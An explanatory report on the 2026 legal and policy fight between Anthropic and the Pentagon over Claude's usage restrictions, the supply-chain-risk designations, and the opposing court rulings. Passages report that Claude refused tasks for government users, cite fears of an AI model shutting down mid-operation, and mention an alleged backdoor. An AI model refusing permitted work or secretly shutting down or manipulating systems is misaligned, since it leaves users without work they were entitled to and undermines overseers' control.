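Amodei wrote that where mass surveillance using AI is legal, it is only because the law "has not yet caught up". The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can automatically combine them into a picture of anyone's life, for huge numbers of people. Anthropic also told the Pentagon that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user had intended. The civil liberties groups ACLU and CDT (2026) filed a court brief supporting Anthropic's campaign for limits. The brief covered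 the breadth of the Pentagon's data collection and the dangers of applying AI to it.

The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose and that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The point about illegality does not address Amodei's concern, which was about data the government may lawfully buy. A presidential memorandum of June 6 bans the use of advanced AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" against citizens, Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* reported, so it also does not cover lawful bulk purchases.

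But the surveillance restriction is also the most vulnerable to the Pentagon's argument about accountability, because Anthropic was asking the military to give up something that Congress had not forbidden, either by choice or because it had not got round to it. The company was entitled to refuse to sell Claude for that purpose, but it had a weaker claim to keep the Pentagon's business on those terms. Amodei conceded as much when he called the choice of contractors the Pentagon's "prerogative".

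### The orders of February 27 to March 6

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Donald Trump posted an order on Truth Social for every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and threatened civil and criminal consequences if it did not help with the phase-out.

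A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. He also barred every military contractor, supplier and partner from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, which would have covered work unrelated to defense.

Civilian agencies began to comply the same day. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude, and the Treasury announced on March 2 that it was ending all use. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which two members of Anthropic's advisory council had led, issued stop-work orders.

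After the announcement, Michael wrote in a four-page memorandum of March 2 that the risk had risen in stages as Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, sought an approval role, used the talks for publicity, and questioned a use of Claude during active operations. Hegseth signed the designation on March 3 under Section 3252 and the broader Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), and Anthropic received the notice on March 4. Hegseth told congressional leaders that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available" (Tiron, 2026, *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk*).

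The designation was narrower than Hegseth's post. Amodei said it covered only the use of Claude as a "direct part of" customers' military contracts. Microsoft's lawyers concluded that the company could keep working with Anthropic on other projects, while Lockheed Martin said it would look to other suppliers (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*).

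On March 6, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered all Pentagon components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, or by early September. The March 6 date appears in Anthropic's brief and in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), which summarizes the appeals court's opinion, but Judge Lin dated the order March 5. The Pentagon also cancelled the July 2025 agreement. Two courts later reached opposite results on whether the designations were lawful.

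### Whether the two threats contradicted each other

Amodei called Hegseth's threats "inherently contradictory" because Hegseth treated Anthropic as a security risk in one and Claude as essential to national security in the other. The threats were not logically contradictory, since a product can be essential while its supplier is unreliable, and the supplier's reliability matters more as the customer's dependence grows. Tiron reported that Claude had until recently been the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud.

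The charge is stronger against the reason the Pentagon eventually gave. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system, and Michael's memorandum described Anthropic as a "hostile party" whose software might contain hidden backdoors. Someone who believed that would be unlikely to want to force the company to keep supplying the software. Judge Lin also thought the two threats were inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage.

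Anthropic made a similar point about the six-month phase-out, but it was less persuasive because Trump announced the phase-out just before the war with Iran. A military going to war may have to keep using a tool it distrusts until it has a replacement.

### Michael's "very close" email

Michael completed his memorandum calling Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat" on March 2, and Hegseth signed the designation on March 3. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." He added that he hoped the new wording would work because he was running out of time. On March 5, Michael wrote on X that there was no active negotiation with Anthropic.

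The email is limited evidence that a deal was near, because it gave one negotiator's opinion and a negotiator short of time has reason to sound hopeful. Axios' *How Anthropic's Pentagon deal could get revived* reported that some people at Anthropic or advising Amodei believed the two sides had been "within inches" of a deal. But a source familiar with Hegseth's thinking told Axios that his bottom line was still "all lawful uses", so Michael and Amodei may have been close to agreeing on wording that Hegseth would have rejected.

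The email is more damaging to the Pentagon's claim about risk, because Michael had written the risk analysis himself and must have known about it when he pressed for a contract. The government's lawyers argued that the continuing talks showed the designation was not a punishment for Anthropic's public statements, since officials who wanted to punish the company would have stopped negotiating. Judge Lin thought the record fitted a different explanation, in which the government wanted to punish Anthropic publicly and might then have made a quiet deal.

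On March 4, The Information published a leaked internal note, which may have made agreement harder. In it, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" and suggested that Anthropic was being punished for not giving Trump "dictator-like praise". Amodei apologised the next day. The note cannot have caused the designation, which Hegseth had already signed.

### What the other companies accepted

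OpenAI announced its own deal for classified networks hours after Hegseth's post. Its amendment, dated February 27, also lets the company place engineers with military units, including combatant commands. OpenAI told The Intercept that the signed agreement rules out three uses of its technology:

- mass domestic surveillance;
- directing autonomous weapons systems;
- "high-stakes automated decisions".

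The first two look much like the restrictions Hegseth had just refused to accept from Anthropic. They are compatible with "any lawful use" if they only restate existing law, but if they go further, Hegseth gave OpenAI what he had denied Anthropic. Outsiders cannot settle the question from the text because the government blacked out the amendment's whole "System Oversight" section. The Intercept interprets the deal as ultimately allowing any use the government considers legal. Axios also doubted that OpenAI's exact wording would satisfy Anthropic, which suggests the wording is weaker. OpenAI later amended the deal, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

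The phrase "minimal refusal rates" comes from what OpenAI and the Pentagon call a draft of an earlier amendment. That document is numbered P00003, and The Intercept also has a document showing that both parties signed a version with that number on February 6. OpenAI says that the Pentagon proposed the phrase and that OpenAI rejected it, and the Pentagon says no active contract with OpenAI contains it. The February 27 amendment has the same heading as the disputed passage, but the government redacted the text under that heading.

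Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon asked for such a model. Claude Gov also refuses less often than the commercial Claude, so this is not necessarily alarming. Khlaaf, of the AI Now Institute, suspects that "minimal" means "little or no safeguards". The documents do not describe which requests the Pentagon wanted the model to accept.

Google and xAI also agreed to follow-up deals for classified networks. The documents released for those two companies contain no oversight section, but the government has not yet released their classified-network contracts, which may contain one.

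On May 1, the Pentagon announced classified-network deals with a larger group of companies and left Anthropic out. IBTimes UK's *The Pentagon Signs 7 Tech Giants for Classified AI Deployment* gives the number of companies as both seven and eight. Its longest list includes OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Oracle, Reflection and Elon Musk's SpaceX. The Pentagon said the tools were for "lawful operational use". That wording matches Hegseth's policy but does not show what limits, if any, each company obtained.

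### The March letter to Congress

Members of both parties criticized the designation. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat on the Armed Services and Intelligence committees, called it "a dangerous misuse" of a tool meant for technology that adversaries control. Neil Chilson, a Republican and former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, said it looked like "massive overreach".

Thirty-five former officials, technology leaders and advocates wrote to the leaders of the House and Senate Armed Services committees on March 5. In the letter, which the Foundation for American Innovation published, they called the designation a "category error", saying Congress had meant such powers for companies beholden to governments like those in Beijing and Moscow. They warned that technology companies would hesitate to work for a government that might try to destroy them over a disagreement,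 that blacklisting a leading American developer would help the country's rivals, and that coercing a company in this way raised First Amendment concerns.

The signers also defended the two restrictions as consistent with the laws of war and the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches. They said the restrictions had broad public support but cited no polling. They asked Congress to investigate the designation, reserve the power to make such designations for foreign threats, and write rules for AI in domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. They wrote that defining the limits should be Congress's responsibility and "not the outcome of a contract dispute". That request partly supports the Pentagon's objection to letting a supplier set the limits, although the signers were equally unwilling to let the Pentagon set them.

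## Court rulings and the removal of Claude, March to December 2026

Anthropic went to court on March 9, 2026, and had to bring two cases because Hegseth had used two laws. It challenged the Section 3252 designation in the federal district court in San Francisco, along with Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with the company. It challenged the FASCSA designation in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, the only court Congress allows to review such orders. Anthropic won the first case in August and lost the second in September.

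### How the two laws differ

Both laws let the Pentagon exclude a supplier that endangers its systems, but FASCSA defines that danger more broadly. Section 3252 covers the risk that an adversary might sabotage or subvert a system. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), FASCSA covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product in order to spy on, deny, disrupt or manipulate its use.

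FASCSA allows an agency to refuse to buy from a supplier and to forbid its contractors to use that supplier on the agency's work. The agency head must first find in writing that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Normally, the agency head must also warn the supplier and consider its response before excluding it, but in urgent cases the notice can come afterwards. Hegseth used this urgent procedure.

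Early orders in the two cases also favored opposite sides. On March 26, Judge Lin issued a 43-page ruling that temporarily blocked the government's actions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* (2026). The Justice Department appealed in early April, but National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* said the administration was reportedly complying in the meantime.

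On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the FASCSA designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of courts managing the Pentagon's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They expedited the case and, NTD reported, called the questions Anthropic raised "novel and difficult".

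### Judge Lin's ruling of August 27

Lin decided the San Francisco case without a trial because the two sides did not dispute the important facts. In a 59-page ruling, she held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism.

Much of the ruling is about how little evidence the government had. The government's entire explanation was a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote after two of the three actions Anthropic was challenging. The memorandum relied mainly on the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to Claude once the military deployed it, but the government had since backed away from that claim. It had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose inner workings people cannot fully inspect.

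The government's remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and its criticism of the Pentagon's views on AI. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no "articulable basis to believe that Anthropic would actually sabotage its model", and concluded that officials had wanted to make a public example of the company.

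The Supreme Court's *Pickering* decision gives the government more room to respond to speech by its own employees, and courts have extended the test to contractors. Lin held that it did not apply here and that Anthropic would have won under it anyway. Anthropic also won on other grounds:

- The Fifth Amendment required the government to hear the company before acting, and the government had not shown any urgency that would excuse the omission.
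- Anthropic did not meet Section 3252's definition of a supply chain risk. The Pentagon admitted that it had made procedural errors, and Lin found that the errors were not harmless.
- Hegseth had no legal authority for his order that contractors stop all business with Anthropic, which Lin called a "secondary boycott".

Lin cancelled the Section 3252 designation and issued a permanent injunction, as Gellis and Masnick (2026) reported on the technology site Techdirt. She did not order anyone to buy Claude, and wrote that the Pentagon is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". Anthropic lost a separation-of-powers claim and some claims against agencies that had done nothing or had taken only interim measures.

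Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute agreed with Lin that invoking national security should not end judicial review. But he argued in the institute's response that she had given too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a key supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. Lin's ruling leaves the Pentagon free to buy from another supplier, but this is only a partial remedy because contractors also build Claude into products they sell to the Pentagon. The Pentagon had a real interest in controlling those uses too, and FASCSA gave it a way to do so.

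### The D.C. Circuit's ruling of September 25

The D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA designation by two votes to one. Judge Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

The outcome depended largely on the word "manipulate". Anthropic argued that Congress had written the law against hostile states and other bad actors, so it should not apply to an American company with no ties to foreign adversaries. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority read the word more broadly, as "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and took "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". On this reading, a company that trains its model to refuse certain tasks is manipulating the model to deny a function. The majority did not doubt that Anthropic's intentions were "noble", but held that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does,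 not why Anthropic does it".

Anthropic told the court that it had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'" in Claude. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". The majority was correct, but its answer applies to every company that trains AI models, and Anthropic differed from the others by insisting on limits the Pentagon did not want.

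The two courts also read the same incidents differently. The majority wrote that Anthropic's restrictions had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion", and that a dispute over an overseas military operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Lin had found no sign that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention suspected malice or negligence in the refusals there, or was unhappy with the fix. The question about the Maduro raid had not persuaded her either.

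The two courts differed partly because the majority gave the Pentagon much more deference on national security, though both accepted that judges owe the government some. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the majority asked whether the Pentagon's fears were reasonable, and took seriously what it called the "deeply sobering prospect" of an AI model shutting down and causing a military operation to fail.

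FASCSA also required Hegseth to show that milder measures were not reasonably available. The majority accepted that he could make "a clean break" because checking every use of Claude by every contractor would have been slow, costly and uncertain. This practical argument could also justify a complete ban on almost any product that many contractors use.

The majority held that any mistake over notice was harmless. The Pentagon had sent Anthropic its supporting documents on March 19, Anthropic had replied, and Hegseth had refused on June 3 to change his mind. The judges reasoned that an earlier chance to respond would not have helped, since the company had made its case and failed. The weakness in this reasoning is that Hegseth had already announced his decision publicly when he considered Anthropic's reply, and an official may find it harder to change a decision after announcing it.

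### Whether the designation punished speech

A company claiming retaliation must prove that it engaged in protected speech, that the government took serious action against it, and that the speech caused the action. The majority agreed with Anthropic on the first two points but rejected the third. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the passage.

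Katsas relied on the order of events. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it an agreement in July 2025 and tried to expand the relationship. Negotiations continued after Amodei's January essay, and the Pentagon acted only after Anthropic refused the contract term. Katsas gave little weight to Hegseth's "pungent" post about the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric". He reasoned that heated language is seldom a sound basis for judging whether an official action is lawful, and that the post was about the refusal.

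This timeline is good evidence that Anthropic's advocacy was not enough to provoke the designation. It is weaker evidence of why the Pentagon did more than end the contract, since ending it would have resolved a disagreement over terms. Lin's account better explains the extra severity, and the majority's better explains the timing. Officials could also have wanted both to get the contract term and to punish a company that had publicly refused it.

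### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson would have decided the case for Anthropic on the wording of FASCSA alone, so she did not reach the free speech question. She argued that "manipulate", listed with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", must mean something similarly hostile, namely "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". Anthropic had told the Pentagon openly what its restrictions were. In her view, Congress had not meant the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits that the government disliked.

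Henderson also objected that, under the majority's reading, a supplier willing and able to enforce its contract terms would pose "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. Whoever replaced Anthropic would then have to agree to the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation.

There are textual arguments for both a broad and a narrow reading. "Maliciously" modifies only one item in the list, and "extract data" does not obviously require malice. Congress also wrote "any person" in FASCSA where Section 3252 has "an adversary", which suggests it wanted the newer law to reach further. But if "manipulate" covers any control over how a product works, the more specific words before it add almost nothing, and courts usually avoid readings that make words redundant. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary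 when Congress's statements described a different kind of threat. Frazier acknowledges that such statements cannot settle a law's meaning, but they are most useful when the text is this ambiguous.

### Why both rulings can stand

| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
| Who must pose the risk | An adversary | "Any person" |
| Was Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No | Yes |
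| Was the lack of earlier notice harmless? | No | Yes |
| Did the government retaliate against speech? | Yes | No |
| Result | Designation cancelled | Designation upheld |

The D.C. Circuit's majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition in Section 3252, but said they did not control a case under FASCSA. Anthropic can therefore meet the FASCSA definition even if it falls outside the one in Section 3252.

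The free speech findings are harder to reconcile, because both courts judged the motives of the same officials in the same week. Both findings can legally stand because the courts ruled on different government orders and neither has authority over the other. Appeals from the San Francisco court go to the Ninth Circuit, and only the Supreme Court could resolve the conflict for both courts.

In practice, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it, but it cannot forbid those contractors to use Claude in the rest of their business. Trump's order no longer stops civilian agencies from using Claude.

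### What CCIA fears for other contractors

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, thinks the Washington ruling endangers its members. Burke Kappler of its litigation centre wrote that the majority had turned a protection against foreign cyber espionage into a potential means of coercion in government purchasing. Companies often restrict how customers may use their products, and they normally state the restrictions openly in the contract. Kappler worries that an agency could now treat such terms as a security risk. He also objects that the decision exposes suppliers to weak procedures, since an agency can exclude a company before hearing its side.

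CCIA joined a brief supporting Anthropic, so it is not neutral, but its concern is well founded because the majority's definition is not limited to AI. A company that can restrict its cloud software or drones through an update might also "manipulate" them under that definition. The remaining protection is the rule that an exclusion must be necessary and milder measures unavailable, but the majority applied that rule leniently. Agencies do have a practical reason for restraint, because they need companies to keep bidding for their work.

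### The request for a rehearing

On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing by the same three judges or by the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) describes four arguments:

- The majority's reading gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, without any evidence of hostility.
- Hegseth skipped the required notice on the strength of one sentence about urgency, and the majority was wrong to call this harmless.
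- Anthropic received less procedural protection than the courts have given to alleged foreign terrorist organisations.
- The majority found no retaliation despite Hegseth's public attacks on the company's "ideology", while Lin had found "direct evidence" of it in the parallel case.

Anthropic warned in its petition that the decision would leave American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The Pentagon told CNBC that it does not comment on pending litigation.

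Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians filed briefs supporting Anthropic. Law360 reported that they argued Anthropic's position strengthens the country's lead in AI and is consistent with Catholic teaching. Most outsiders who took an interest in the case had sided with Anthropic from the beginning. Its supporters before the September ruling included 149 former judges, employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity, and the libertarian Cato Institute.

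The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Morse pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings favouring the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample, and full-court rehearings are rare, but a divided panel and a conflicting ruling in California improve Anthropic's chances. No decision had been reported by early December.

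It is unclear whether the government appealed Lin's August ruling. The usual 60-day deadline for such an appeal would have passed in late October. The government had challenged her March injunction within about a week.

### The end of the 2025 agreements

The Pentagon had cancelled its contracts with Anthropic by April 8, when the D.C. Circuit mentioned the cancellation in its order. The July 2025 prototype agreement therefore ended at least fifteen months early. Neither ruling restores the agreement, because Lin left the Pentagon free to choose its suppliers and the D.C. Circuit upheld Claude's exclusion.

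The government also ended the GSA's one-dollar deal before its one-year term was up. Lin's August ruling removed the legal barrier to civilian use, but the term would have expired about two weeks before the ruling anyway. Agencies could use Claude in September 2026, but they could not count on paying $1.

Lin noted in August that the government was discussing collaboration with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, "in an array of sensitive ...". She saw this as further evidence that officials did not really believe the company was a saboteur. The talks do not show that any agency had started using Mythos, and different parts of the government may have disagreed about Anthropic.

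### Claude's removal from military systems

The Pentagon still used Claude in the Iran war after the ban. By early April it had begun removing Claude from its systems, under orders to finish "as soon as practical" and by early September at the latest.

Removing Claude from classified work took longer, and the plan was to finish by October. The Pentagon told the BBC that month that it had stopped using Claude, but the BBC's sources gave a different account. Outsiders can't easily check, because much of the military's access to Claude came through other companies' software on classified networks. The Pentagon could also have stopped using Claude directly while a contractor's product still contained it.

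### The cost to Anthropic

Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business and damaged its reputation, Reuters reported in September. In March, it had given the D.C. Circuit evidence of possible cancellations worth between hundreds of millions and billions of dollars. Only losses near the top of that range would seriously hurt a company of Anthropic's size.

The prototype agreement was capped at $200 million, so most of any loss in the billions must have come from other customers, such as defense contractors that dropped Claude or companies that did not want to depend on a blacklisted supplier.

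The two courts also disagreed about the harm to Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit called the financial risk "relatively contained" in April, while Lin wrote in August that the government's actions threatened to "cripple" the company. Lin considered all the measures together, including the ban on any commercial dealings with military contractors, which would have done far more damage than the FASCSA order alone. Anthropic had a reason to emphasize its financial losses in court, and it was financially healthy enough to sell shares to the public in November.
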